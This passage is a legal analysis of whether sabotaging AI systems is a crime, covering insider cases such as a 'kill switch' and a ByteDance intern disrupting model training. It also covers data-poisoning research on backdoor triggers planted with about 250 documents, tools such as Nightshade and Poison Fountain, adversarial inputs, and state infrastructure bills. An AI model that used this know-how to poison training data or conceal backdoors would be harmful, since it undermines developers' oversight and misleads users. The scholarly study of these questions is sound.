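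The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes how Lu began sabotaging his employer's systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and his access to them. He wrote code that kept creating new processes until the servers crashed, and he deleted colleagues' profile files. He also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. It was triggered on 9 September 2019, affecting thousands of users around the world. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In August 2025, a judge sentenced Lu to four years in prison.

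The evidence of intent was unusually strong. Lu had named the kill switch "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". Active Directory was the company's list of user accounts. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* reports that he called another program "Hakai", Japanese for "destruction". His search history showed that he had looked up how to hide processes and delete files quickly.

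The two offices differ on whether the company put Lu on leave that day or dismissed him. Both say he worked there until October, which fits leave better. The distinction probably made no difference to his guilt, because he had planted the code while he still had access and no employer would have approved it.

An engineer at an AI company could write almost the same program, one that deletes every saved copy of a model when his account closes. Prosecutors could charge him in the same way, without having to explain to a jury how a model learns.

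### The ByteDance intern

In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, brought a civil case in Beijing against a former intern, Tian Keyu. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that the company accused him of altering code to disrupt the training of internal models. It sought 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance said that Tian had tampered with the project in June and July because he was unhappy about how resources were allocated, and that it had dismissed him in August.

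NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* reports that ByteDance rejected rumours of losses in the millions of dollars as "seriously exaggerated" and said the interference had affected a research project but not its official projects or other business. A company has obvious reasons to play down such an incident, but ByteDance was also asking a court for money, so it had some reason not to make the harm sound trivial.

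The court found that Tian had breached his contract. It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his wages, according to UDN's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, a Taiwanese report that draws on Bloomberg. The payment is about 6% of the damages ByteDance had claimed. UDN also reports that Tian said he had shut down another intern's project to free computing power for other researchers. According to am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*, a Hong Kong report of what he told Bloomberg, he admitted that he thought other people's research less valuable than his own, and that he interfered with their training to get more computing power for himself. Both accounts are second-hand, so it's hard to know which is closer to what he said.

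Neither version would be much of a defence to the American damage offence. Someone who ruins a colleague's training run to get the chips it is using still intends to ruin it, even if he would have preferred to get them another way. He would do better to argue that he had permission. Researchers who share computers may have the right to stop certain jobs, and prosecutors would have to show that this right didn't extend to altering a colleague's code. The cost of finding the fault and repeating the training could easily exceed the $5,000 threshold for a longer sentence.

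UDN and am730 don't mention any criminal charge against Tian. That doesn't show his conduct was lawful in China, since a company can bring a claim for breach of contract whether or not prosecutors bring charges.

### What happened to each of them

An employer can dismiss and sue a saboteur, but only the state can imprison him. Federal prosecutors took up the cases of Thomas and Lu, who each caused failures in working systems that staff or customers relied on. ByteDance dismissed Tian, reported him to his university and sued him over what it described as damage to a research project.

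The financial penalties weren't very different. Tian's 500,000 yuan is roughly $70,000, about half of what the American court ordered Thomas to repay, and Tian lost his wages too. The larger difference is that Thomas and Lu also lost their liberty. Losing his internship and a lawsuit didn't shut Tian out of the industry. He went on to found an AI laboratory, and UDN reports that investors have put $30 million into it at a valuation of $200 million.

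A company can also keep sabotage private. It might repair the model, let the person leave and avoid having to explain to customers how an employee was able to do it. Nobody outside would hear about such a case, so we can't use these examples to estimate how often insiders sabotage AI systems or how often prosecutors charge them.

### When staff object to their employer's work

Thomas, Lu and Tian had ordinary workplace grievances. An AI engineer might have a more principled objection, for example if her manager told her to train a model for a weapons project she thought was dangerous.

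If she refuses, the company might dismiss her and she might be in breach of her contract, but she hasn't committed the CFAA's damage offence, because she hasn't done anything to a computer.

She could also accept the task and work slowly. That isn't criminal damage, because the company's existing models and data work as well as they did before. Other laws can punish an omission in special circumstances, as in the Home Office's example of the nuclear contractor working for a foreign power. Otherwise, the company can dismiss her and perhaps bring a civil claim. She might argue that she agreed to do certain work for a salary and never promised to advance every aim of the company. Her colleagues could fairly reply that she is deceiving them and is free to resign, and I think the charge of dishonesty is hard to answer.

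If she reports the danger to a regulator or a journalist, she doesn't impair the system either. *Van Buren* gives her some protection if she takes documents as evidence, because taking files she is already allowed to open isn't "exceeding authorised access", whatever her reason. She could still break a confidentiality agreement, or the laws on trade secrets and classified information, unless a whistleblower exemption covers her.

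The engineer risks prison if she quietly weakens the model. If she adds random noise to the finished weights, she sends a command that impairs the model, she means to impair it, and she has no permission. That should be enough to convict her under *Thomas*. Her belief that she is protecting the public might persuade prosecutors not to charge her or a judge to be lenient, but it doesn't give her the owner's permission. If she only withholds her work, contract law alone applies, because criminal law becomes relevant only when she deliberately damages something that already exists.

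It's less clear whether she could be convicted if she trained a new model badly from the start, for example by choosing settings she knew were poor. The Fifth Circuit noted that some courts require a negative effect on the system to find damage. A federal court in New York had described damage as leaving a system unable to operate as it did when the owner first got it. A model that was trained badly from the start never operated any better, so her lawyer could argue she hadn't damaged it. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if she had corrupted a dataset the company already owned, because they could point to good data she made worse.

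An engineer with the right to edit a chatbot's system prompt might secretly rewrite it so that the chatbot promotes his own politics. The service would keep running, but the unapproved change arguably impairs the integrity of the instructions. The maximum sentence could still be only a year if the company quickly repaired the prompt, as it could when an owner restores a deleted file from a backup, even if millions of people had read the chatbot's answers.

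Proving intent would often be harder than it was in Thomas's case. At his trial, witnesses said his changes didn't look like a normal malfunction or a novice's mistakes. In AI research, training runs often fail and researchers often choose bad settings, so an expert would find it harder to rule out an honest error. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, warn that a malicious insider could corrupt training data, training code or the automated graders that developers use in training. They think the effects could build up over successive models and be difficult to detect.

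Permission would also be harder to judge, because AI companies sometimes want damaged or altered models, whereas the Fifth Circuit assumed that an employer would rarely if ever authorise someone to harm its own computers. Delaney and colleagues describe staff using versions without the usual safety filters, and a researcher might have to remove a model's safeguards to test what it can do. Another researcher with the same access could remove them as an act of sabotage. A written record of who may change which model, and for what purpose, would help prosecutors tell the two apart and would protect the honest researcher.

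Without such a record, she might argue that the offence is too vague to apply to her. The court rejected that argument from Thomas because it thought his own conduct was plainly illegal. He had apparently thought so too. A couple of weeks after the sabotage, before the FBI had contacted him, he told his friend that he might have broken the law and, when asked which one, named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

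## Is corrupting training data or tricking a model a crime?

Thomas, Lu and Tian all worked for the companies whose systems they damaged. Someone who corrupts a model by posting text online doesn't need a job at the developer or a password, because the developer's software collects the text. Under American law, this probably isn't a crime if he only posts the text on his own website, but it probably is if he sends it directly to a system that learns from its users. Tricking a finished model, such as with a doctored image, is harder to charge as a computer crime, although what the person does next may be another kind of crime.

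### How a few web pages can affect a model

Developers gather much of their training text with crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to improve the predictions. If an odd phrase keeps appearing beside the same odd behaviour, the model can learn to link them, so that the phrase triggers the behaviour. Ordinary tests can miss this backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase.

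*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, as earlier researchers had assumed. If so, the largest models would be the hardest to poison. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with larger models trained on more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to try to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

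A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion word fragments in the training data, or 0.00016%. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also found it at the later stage of training, when they taught models to answer harmful requests only if the trigger was present.

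The study doesn't show that 250 web pages would corrupt a chatbot the public uses. Souly and colleagues put the documents into the training data themselves, and they didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might take more documents to teach. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size, which goes well beyond the evidence, since the largest model tested had 13 billion weights. Still, the study makes it plausible that one person could do this kind of damage without much money or a break-in.

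### Posting poison on your own website

Suppose a man puts 250 poisoned pages on his own website, a developer's crawler downloads them, and the developer's next model has a backdoor. American prosecutors would struggle to use any offence that requires him to have accessed a computer. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered Amazon's claim against Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on customers' behalf. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that "access" means entering the computer system itself, and that the customers, not Perplexity, had done this. The ruling was preliminary and depended on how that agent worked. But if access means entry, the man hasn't accessed the developer's system, because the developer's crawler ­visited his website.

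That leaves the CFAA's intentional damage offence, which requires a transmission instead of access.

The offence covers transmitting information as well as code, so a web page could qualify, but it's doubtful that the man with the website caused its transmission. Mohr, in *Zero-Day Delivery* (2024), a law-journal note on military AI, thinks he probably didn't, because the developer has to choose to download the page and accepts some risk by taking data from the internet. A prosecutor could answer that a web server sends a page whenever a crawler asks for it, and that he put the pages there for that purpose. Courts have read "transmission" broadly before. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes *United States v. Mitra*, in which a court applied the word to a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system. Mitra sent that signal himself, though, whereas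 the man with the website waited for a crawler to request his pages.

The damage would have to be to the developer's computers, since his own server still works. If the developer was updating a model that already worked, prosecutors could compare it before and after. If it was training a new one, they would face the same problem as with an engineer who trains a model badly from the start, because no better version ever existed. They could instead argue that he damaged the dataset. *FALC* (2026), a paper on AI forensics, calls data poisoning a crime and suggests that investigators compare the data before and after the change. That works well if someone altered the dataset after the developer acquired it, but less well here, because the pages were already corrupt when they arrived.

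Authorisation is probably the easier issue. The developer chose to collect the page but never agreed to have its model sabotaged, and Thomas's defence failed because of the same distinction.

Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant wanted to cause damage, which protects most people who post nonsense. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes inventing a ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. That speed suggests that the chatbots found the page by searching the web, although Schneier presents this as poisoned training data. If they did, no model's weights changed, and it's hard to say what the writer damaged, even though he evidently meant to fool the chatbots.

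The last difficulty is causation. Morris's program spread by itself, but a poisoned page stays where it is until someone fetches it. I doubt this alone would clear the man with the website, because courts don't usually excuse a defendant whose victim did what he was counting on. It would be harder to prove that his pages caused the fault and not someone else's, because the developer also filtered the data and trained the model further. If a filter had removed his pages, prosecutors could still consider charging an attempt.

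British prosecutors wouldn't need to prove a transmission, and recklessness would be enough. But they would have to persuade a court that publishing a page on one computer is an unauthorised act in relation to another, and that the person who published it knew the act was unauthorised.

### Feeding a model directly

The case is much stronger when an attacker sends the poisoned data directly to the system. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) consider services that retrain their models on user feedback. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of its release, after trolls got it to share racist comments. Siva Kumar and colleagues think poisoning a model this way is probably criminal damage, because the attacker knowingly transmits the messages and they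 impair the system's integrity. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) makes the weaker claim that a CFAA violation is plausible.

Calo and colleagues think the attacker might have a defence. They imagine a start-up that invites the public to rate pictures of behaviour as risky or cautious, then uses the ratings to train a model that scores creditworthiness. Teenagers submit thousands of pictures of skateboarders, all rated cautious. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and defaults.

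The teenagers didn't bypass any security, and the company had asked for their ratings. Calo and colleagues compare them to the defendant in *United States v. Kane*, who discovered that pressing a video poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it pay out. The court declined to treat this as a CFAA offence. The comparison seems weak to me, because Kane exploited a flaw already in the machine, while the teenagers created one.

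### Tricking a finished model

Other attackers leave the training data alone and give a trained model an input that it misreads. Researchers have added noise to X-rays, for example, so that a model classified abnormal ones as normal. Siva Kumar and colleagues think this is unlikely to break the CFAA, because nobody has corrupted or deleted anything. Mohr agrees, since the model still gives correct answers to other inputs.

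However, Siva Kumar and colleagues say that queries do impair a system's integrity when they make a model do a job its owner never intended, such as solving the picture puzzles that websites use to block spam accounts. I find that hard to reconcile with their view of the X-rays, because neither attack changes the model.

Calo and colleagues think the law is unclear even for dangerous tricks. In one of their examples, the founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars misread them, and someone is hurt in a crash. A judge might well accept that the founder transmitted information to the car, because courts tend to read the CFAA broadly when public safety is at stake. But a shoplifter who wears make-up designed to fool facial recognition does much the same thing to a camera, and a ruling against the founder could make it a federal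 crime to wear such make-up past government cameras at an airport.

Prosecutors don't need the CFAA to charge the founder or the shoplifter, because he tampered with a road sign and injured someone, and she stole from a shop. The teenager who got the loan may have committed fraud, and *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* predicts that prosecutors will add wire fraud to some charges of this sort. A fraud charge wouldn't fit someone who only wanted a model to fail, because he isn't trying to get anyone's money or property.

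### An artist, a campaigner and a foreign agent

Some artists alter their pictures before posting them. Glaze, a free tool, makes small changes, invisible to people, that make a picture look to an AI model as if it were in a different style. Fordham IPLJ's *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* (2024) presents it as a kind of self-defence for people who can't afford a long legal battle. A related tool, Nightshade, is more aggressive because it pollutes the training data. Scientific American reports that hundreds of thousands of people have downloaded it. Ben Zhao, one of its developers, hopes it will make training on unlicensed images slower and more expensive, so that companies decide to pay for them.

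An artist who uses Glaze wants to keep models from learning her style, not to break them. An artist who uses Nightshade is closer to intending damage, but she changes only her own pictures, posts them for people to look at, and would be happy if AI companies left them alone. It's hard to imagine a jury convicting her. She may also do little damage, since researchers found significant weaknesses in both tools, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025).

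In January 2026, activists launched Poison Fountain, which encourages website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted data. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* says the data includes code with subtle errors, and that supporters see the project as a response to the threat of advanced AI. Futurism, citing a source who spoke to The Register, reports that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

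Poison Fountain's stated purpose would give prosecutors most of the evidence of intent they needed. Its members would also find it harder to say that they were merely publishing, because they are trying to reach machines, and placing a link for crawlers looks more like causing a transmission than posting a picture in an online gallery does. A website owner who added the link, knowing its purpose, might be an accomplice. But Mohr's objection would apply here too, because the developers would still have chosen to send their crawlers.

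Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal the login details of engineers at an American AI company, study how it filters its data and then flood public code repositories with material that will pass the filters. The company's coding assistant starts writing insecure software for American users. The officers commit a crime as soon as they log in with the stolen details, whatever happens to the model afterwards.

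If they only posted the material, American prosecutors would have the same trouble proving a transmission as in the campaigner's case. The federal sabotage law might apply, but only if the model counted as national-defence material. Britain's National Security Act has no such condition, so it would be easier to use against a similar attack on Britain. Either government would first have to find out who posted the material.

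### Is it publishing or an attack?

The best case for prosecuting the campaigner relies on earlier rulings about email. Calo and colleagues describe *United States v. Carlson*, in which a court found that a man had violated the CFAA by sending thousands of messages to a single address. In *Pulte Homes*, a civil case, an appeals court held that a flood of calls and emails could damage a company's systems by making them harder to use. Emails and calls are normally legal, but these were meant to disrupt. A prosecutor could say the same about poisoned web pages. Each page might be harmless alone, but the campaigner posts them to spoil a model together, and the result could be as bad as if he had broken in and altered the weights.

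The counterargument is that Carlson chose his target and sent messages into its system, while someone who publishes a web page doesn't send anything. People post false, useless and badly written material all the time, and it's usually legal. A student's faulty program could teach a model the same mistake as a saboteur's. Mohr warns that if making bad data available counted as transmitting it, liability could be overwhelming, because people upload so much. The intent requirement would protect the student from conviction, but perhaps not from investigation, particularly if he had also criticised AI companies. A defendant could also raise freedom of speech, but it's uncertain how much this would help if the text was written only for machines.

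I think the reply succeeds under current American law if the poisoned data is on a public page that anyone can read or ignore. It gets weaker the more the attacker targets a particular developer, and it fails if he submits the data himself.

Experts disagree about whether Congress should change the law. Participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) thought it was too early for comprehensive legislation on AI vulnerabilities. Calo and colleagues want Congress to clarify the CFAA and exempt research into whether AI systems can withstand attacks. They also suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against companies whose products are too easy to trick.

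Mohr wants Congress to amend the CFAA to cover more attacks on AI systems. But he points out that for the military systems he studies, a simpler answer to poisoned public data is not to train on public data. A company that needs much of the internet to build its chatbot can't easily do this.

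## How would a new offence be drafted, and whom might it catch by mistake?

Congress could amend the CFAA, as Mohr proposes, or a legislature could write a separate offence. American state legislators tried the second approach in 2026, although their bills were about critical infrastructure in general, not AI in particular.

The most detailed text is the *Critical Infrastructure Security Act*, which covers trespass, drones, hacking, theft and sabotage. It is a model bill from ALEC, an association of state legislators that writes bills for states to copy, and it has no legal force until a state passes it. ALEC's members approved it at their 2026 annual meeting, and the board has since finalised it.

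The adopted wording may differ from the posted draft, which seems to be missing some sections. Its opening lines mention exceptions, restitution and civil remedies, but no section deals with them. One definition refers to a Section 14, though the text stops at Section 12. The draft also defines "authorized person" and then never uses the term.

Drafters of a new offence have to decide what it protects, what it forbids and what the accused must have intended. They also have to decide how much harm prosecutors must prove, when permission is a defence, who is exempt and how severe the penalty should be.

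### What the law protects

One option is to define the offence by the importance of the target. The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* (2026), which took effect on 1 October, covers physical and virtual systems and assets on which the state, a county or a municipality depends so heavily that losing them would cripple an interest such as public health or economic security. A model that dispatches a county's ambulances might qualify, but a developer's most expensive research model might not, because nobody outside the company depends on it yet.

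ALEC's draft has a similar test, but it also lists many facilities that count automatically, including data centres. Prosecutors therefore wouldn't have to show that a data centre was important, even if it stored only personal photographs. Models aren't on the list, so a model would count only if it met the general test itself, or if a court treated the files on a data centre's servers as part of the data centre.

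Other bills protect particular networks or equipment. A Hawaii bill, tracked in Civil Beat's *SB 2377* (2026), would have added broadband, wireless and cable television to a list that already included power and banking. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3093* (2026) covers equipment in a critical infrastructure facility. MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 5792* (2026) describes a bill against interfering with a facility's operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. In a data centre, that would include the cooling pumps but probably not the AI models.

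A second Michigan bill, the Michigan Legislature's *Substitute for House Bill No. 5465* (2026), protects premises from trespassers. A physical barrier must generally enclose the site completely, and the owner must put up signs. The barrier and signs give people fair warning, but the bill does nothing about remote attacks.

Only one of these texts protects AI systems as such. Peralta, Velasco and Cassuto (2025), in *Model Law on Artificial Intelligence and Crime*, drafted offences for EL PAcCTO 2.0, an EU-funded programme on justice and security in Latin America and the Caribbean. Countries there can copy the model law, adapt it or ignore it. Article 8 punishes fraudulently modifying or destroying an AI system in two situations:

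- The person's sole purpose is to commit an offence in the model law, such as fraud.
- The system is used for decisions that affect third parties, and the interference is likely to affect those decisions.

These conditions make sense because Peralta and colleagues borrow a definition of an AI system from European law that is broad enough to include a spam filter, and few people would want a special crime of tampering with spam filters. But the conditions exclude some of the most obvious sabotage. Tian, the ByteDance intern, interfered with a research project that wasn't making decisions about anyone, apparently to get computing power rather than to commit another crime. Article 8 probably wouldn't cover him or an engineer who deleted an unreleased model out of spite.

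| Text | What it protects | Does it protect AI as such? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues, Article 8 | AI systems used for decisions about third parties, or attacked in order to commit a listed offence | Yes | Published in 2025, not binding |
| ALEC, posted draft | Vital facilities and systems, with data centres on the list | No, unless a model is itself vital | Adopted as a model policy in 2026 |
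| Maryland General Assembly, SB 482 | Vital systems, against computer attacks | No, unless a model is itself vital | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Civil Beat, Hawaii SB 2377 | Vital systems, with a list of networks and services | No, unless a model is itself vital | Failed |
| Illinois General Assembly, SB 3093 | Equipment in critical facilities | No | No progress since January 2026 |
| MichiganVotes, HB 5792 | Technology that controls physical processes | No | Sent to committee in April 2026 |
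| Michigan Legislature, HB 5465 | Enclosed premises with signs | No | Introduced in January 2026 |

The bills' fates are weak evidence of their quality. Hawaii's Senate passed its bill 25–0 and a House committee approved it 6–0, but it didn't get past the next committee. The Senate had given it an effective date in 2050 to encourage further discussion, and the House committee moved the date to the year 3000. Maryland's House voted 131–0 for its bill (Maryland General Assembly, 2026). The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists the think tank R Street Institute and the power company FirstEnergy among the supporters.

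### What it forbids

In any state that adopted it, ALEC's damage offence would fill a gap in federal law by covering someone who floods a private data centre or smashes its pumps. It applies to anyone who knowingly damages, defaces, alters or disables critical infrastructure property without authority, whether physically or by computer command.

The draft has a separate, more serious offence of sabotage for people who intend to impair the operation, security or availability of infrastructure. They can commit it by causing damage, introducing malicious code, interfering with repairs or, unusually, concealing "a material defect, vulnerability, unauthorized access mechanism, or compromise". Suppose an engineer finds a backdoor that somebody else built into a model, and hides the evidence so that the backdoor will keep working. He hasn't sent any code or changed the model, so he would be hard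 to charge under the CFAA. The concealment clause fits his conduct well, provided the model counts as critical infrastructure.

Maryland's new provisions cover only computer acts, such as entering a system without authorisation, so they don't apply to someone who cuts a data centre's power cables. But Maryland defines "access" to include communicating with a computer or storing data in it, which is much wider than the Ninth Circuit's definition, entering a computer. Maryland prosecutors might therefore have a somewhat better chance against a campaigner who posts poisoned web pages for crawlers to collect, if they could show that the model was vital.

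Hawaii's bill originally forbade "damage" without defining it, and two Senate committees warned that this could cause unnecessary litigation. The Judiciary Committee then borrowed a definition from elsewhere in the state's code. The definition resembles the CFAA's but also includes networks. It covers deleted weights, and it covers the copper thieves the committees were worried about, since cutting a cable interrupts a network. It covers ordinary vandalism less well. Someone who broke every window of a power station without interrupting the supply might not have "damaged" it under this definition.

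Peralta and colleagues chose the widest wording. Besides fraudulent modification, their Article 8 covers "any voluntary intervention intended to alter the foreseeable functioning" of an AI system. This could include some attacks that American law handles badly, such as feeding a model doctored X-rays, but it also covers routine maintenance. A bank employee who updates a lending model intends to change how it works, and the update will affect decisions about customers. Read literally, Article 8 makes that update a crime. Peralta and colleagues presumably meant "fraudulent" to apply to the whole sentence, and they could fix the problem by adding "without right", as they do in several other articles.

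### Intention and harm

ALEC's hacking offence applies to people who act "intentionally and maliciously". The draft defines "maliciously" to include an intent to "materially interfere with the lawful operation or security of critical infrastructure". So an intruder who shuts down a model because he believes it is dangerous counts as acting maliciously even if he bears no ill will.

Maryland's act has two offences. The first applies to someone who commits an unauthorised computer act intending to impair critical infrastructure, even if nothing fails, and carries up to five years in prison. The second applies when an unauthorised act impairs the infrastructure or locks out an authorised user, and carries up to ten. The person must act "intentionally, willfully, and without authorization", but it's unclear whether he must also have intended the impairment. If not, an intruder who accidentally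 crashed a hospital's system while looking around could face twice the maximum sentence of one who tried to crash it and failed.

It's also uncertain whether the accused must know what he is attacking. Hawaii's bill, which applied to anyone who "intentionally or knowingly damages any critical infrastructure facility", didn't settle this. A thief who strips copper from a cable knows he is damaging the cable, but he may not know that a hospital depends on it. The same problem arose in the Mesa substation case.

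None of these offences clearly covers the reckless insider whom the CFAA misses. Under ALEC's draft, he would have to know that he was causing damage, and knowing that he might cause it would not be enough.

Drafters can also protect people by requiring a minimum amount of harm, but under these texts the amount of harm mostly affects the sentence, not whether there is a crime. ALEC's damage offence is a felony however minor the damage. Its verbs include "defaces", so a person who sprayed a slogan on a data centre's outside wall would commit a felony even if the paint washed off the next day.

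### Permission and exemptions

Every draft needs to exclude owners who damage their own systems. Hawaii's bill forbade damage without "the owner or operator's consent", and Illinois's requires a lack of authorisation from the facility. This is awkward for AI because the company that runs the building often doesn't own the model inside it. If a data centre operator deliberately wiped a customer's model, it could argue that the facility had consented, and the customer's consent would be irrelevant.

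ALEC's definition of "without authority" includes exceeding authorised access "in a manner the person knows is prohibited". A prosecutor could use this to revive the argument that the Supreme Court rejected in *Van Buren*. Van Buren knew that his department banned personal searches, so he might well have exceeded his access under a state law with this wording. He was also hoping to be paid, and the definition of "maliciously" includes seeking an unlawful benefit. Employees' criminal liability could again depend on how their employer worded its computer policy.

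Exemptions for researchers and journalists may let them possess a tool, but they have to look elsewhere for permission to use it. Maryland allows people to possess ransomware, software that locks a computer until the victim pays, if they have a genuine scientific, testing, news or similar reason. The exemption covers only possession, not the new infrastructure offences. Peralta and colleagues exempt authorised testing from their offence of making or supplying criminal tools, but not expressly from Article 8.

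ALEC's draft offers even weaker protection. Its findings, which explain why the legislature is acting, state that journalism, labour activity, peaceful advocacy and authorised security research shouldn't be crimes merely because they happen near critical infrastructure. A judge might consult the findings if a clause were ambiguous, but they don't create a defence.

### Penalties

Hawaii's bill made all damage to critical infrastructure a class C felony. The state's Office of the Public Defender objected that prosecutors could already charge such damage under ordinary property laws, as anything from a petty misdemeanour to a class B felony depending on its severity. The new offence would therefore have been too harsh for minor damage, such as a dented cabinet, and more lenient than the existing class B charge for the worst attacks.

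Illinois's bill grades the offence by the cost of the damage. Damage of up to $500 is a Class 4 felony, damage of up to $10,000 is a Class 3 felony, and damage above that is a Class 2 felony, the most serious of the three. Cost is a poor measure of how serious an attack on AI is. Destroying one rack of AI chips would easily cause more than $10,000 in damage, so it would be the same class of felony as destroying the whole building. A backdoor in a model might cost almost nothing to remove once someone found it, but could do enormous harm before then.

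ALEC's draft grades the offence mainly by its consequences, which makes more sense. Death, serious injury or a "substantial interruption" of an essential service raises the grade, as does working for a foreign government. States set the penalties themselves, although the draft suggests some. But substantial interruption appears both in the list of factors that raise the penalty for hacking and in a general list of aggravating circumstances, so it's unclear whether prosecutors could use one outage to raise the grade twice. The general list also includes committing the offence during a declared emergency, even an unrelated one.

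### Five people at a data centre

Suppose a state passed ALEC's posted draft unchanged, and five people came to the authorities' attention at a data centre that trains and runs AI models.

The first is a contractor who uses his own login to plant code that deletes a customer's model and its backups. He knows he isn't allowed to do this and intends the harm, so he commits the hacking offence, and the destructive code raises it to a higher class of felony. He has probably committed sabotage too. Prosecutors could easily prove the case, but they could also charge him under the CFAA. The hacking section may even be too broad, because its list of targets includes "a computer" without requiring that the computer belong to critical infrastructure. A court would probably infer that limit from the name of the offence, but the drafters should have stated it.

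The second is a protester who sits down on a public road in front of the gate. She hasn't entered the site or damaged anything, but she intends to obstruct the data centre's operation, and if she blocks a repair crew, she is interfering with repairs. Those two facts satisfy the definition of sabotage, a more serious felony than smashing the equipment without intending to obstruct the centre's operation.

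If she moves a few metres forward, past a sign marking a restricted area, she also commits unauthorised entry. This is normally a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony if she has a previous conviction under the Act, so someone who trespassed peacefully at two sit-ins could be a felon after the second. It also becomes a felony if the governor has declared an emergency, even for a flood in another part of the state. The draft's clause on protest wouldn't help her, because it only stops prosecutors from treating protest by itself as proof of terrorist intent.

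The hacking offence doesn't apply to a security researcher who probes the company's cloud service without permission, finds a weakness and reports it privately. The offence requires malice, and she doesn't intend to harm anyone or interfere with the service. This is an improvement on a rule that punishes all unauthorised access.

A researcher whom the company has hired could be in a worse position on paper. Her job may be to plant a harmless piece of malicious code and try to defeat the company's security. The hacking offence exempts her because she has permission, but the sabotage offence mentions permission only when it refers back to the damage offence. She could argue that she intended to strengthen the security, not defeat it, and no sensible prosecutor would charge her, but she shouldn't have to rely on either.

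The whistleblower is most at risk. He discovers that the company has ignored a fault in its fire-suppression system, copies the internal reports and gives them to a journalist. The draft makes it an offence to steal "critical infrastructure information", which includes non-public information about a facility's vulnerabilities, with intent to deprive the owner of its "use or benefit". The company still has its reports, but prosecutors could argue that he deprived it of the benefit of keeping them secret. The journalist could also be caught, because the offence covers anyone who receives such information with reason to believe it was stolen.

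The draft proposes a maximum of 15 years in prison for this theft, even if the information is worth less than $25,000. That is more than the CFAA's ten-year maximum for intentionally destroying a model. *Van Buren* wouldn't protect him because it only interprets the CFAA. The draft also has no exemption for reporting a danger.

An engineer finds a serious bug in the software that controls the cooling system and hides it because he is afraid of losing his job. He has concealed a material defect, but he hopes nothing will go wrong, so he lacks the intent that sabotage requires. He would be a saboteur if he hid the bug because he wanted the cooling to fail. The intent requirement also protects a company that keeps a security flaw quiet for a few weeks while it prepares a fix.

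These two engineers are hard to tell apart. Lu's program had a name that gave him away, but a frightened engineer and a malicious one may both close a bug report and say nothing. If the frightened one had also complained about his manager, prosecutors might persuade a jury that he wanted revenge. The draft's wording protects him in principle, but the threat of a sabotage charge might still make him less willing to admit the mistake later, when the company most needs him to.

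### Protest and the drafters' reply

Illinois legislators have been proposing such offences since at least 2019, and critics have objected to them on behalf of protesters. In Capitol News Illinois' *Opponents say bill would deter protesters of energy industries in Illinois*, Cary Shepherd of the Illinois Environmental Council said an earlier version of the bill sounded as if it were about places like nuclear power plants, but could apply to someone who caused "minor damage to an abandoned rail yard". He also pointed out that trespass and damage were already crimes, and called the bill "nothing but an increase in sentencing". Denzler, a supporter, replied that more protesters were intentionally damaging or destroying infrastructure.

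Both have a point, but Denzler's justifies only an offence aimed at damage. Illinois's drafts have moved some way towards that. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB1304* (2019) covered anyone who "knowingly damages, destroys, vandalizes, defaces, or tampers with" equipment, and made the offence a Class 1 felony however small the damage. The 2026 bill drops "vandalizes" and "defaces", requires intention and grades the offence by cost. It also covers trespassers only if they intend to damage, destroy or tamper with equipment. A protester who climbed the fence to hang a banner would no longer commit the infrastructure offence, though she could still face an ordinary trespass charge. Shepherd's complaint about minor damage would still apply, because even $50 of intentional damage would be a felony.

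The drafters generally expect intent requirements and protection for lawful protest to keep innocent people out of prison. The Illinois bill shows that an intent requirement can work when the offence requires intent to damage something. It doesn't work when intent to obstruct is enough, as it can be in ALEC's sabotage offence, because the purpose of a blockade is to obstruct.

An exemption for lawful protest would do little to protect the woman at the gate either, because blocking a road is often already illegal. Whether she faces a fine or a felony record would depend on how the offence defines sabotage and grades its severity.

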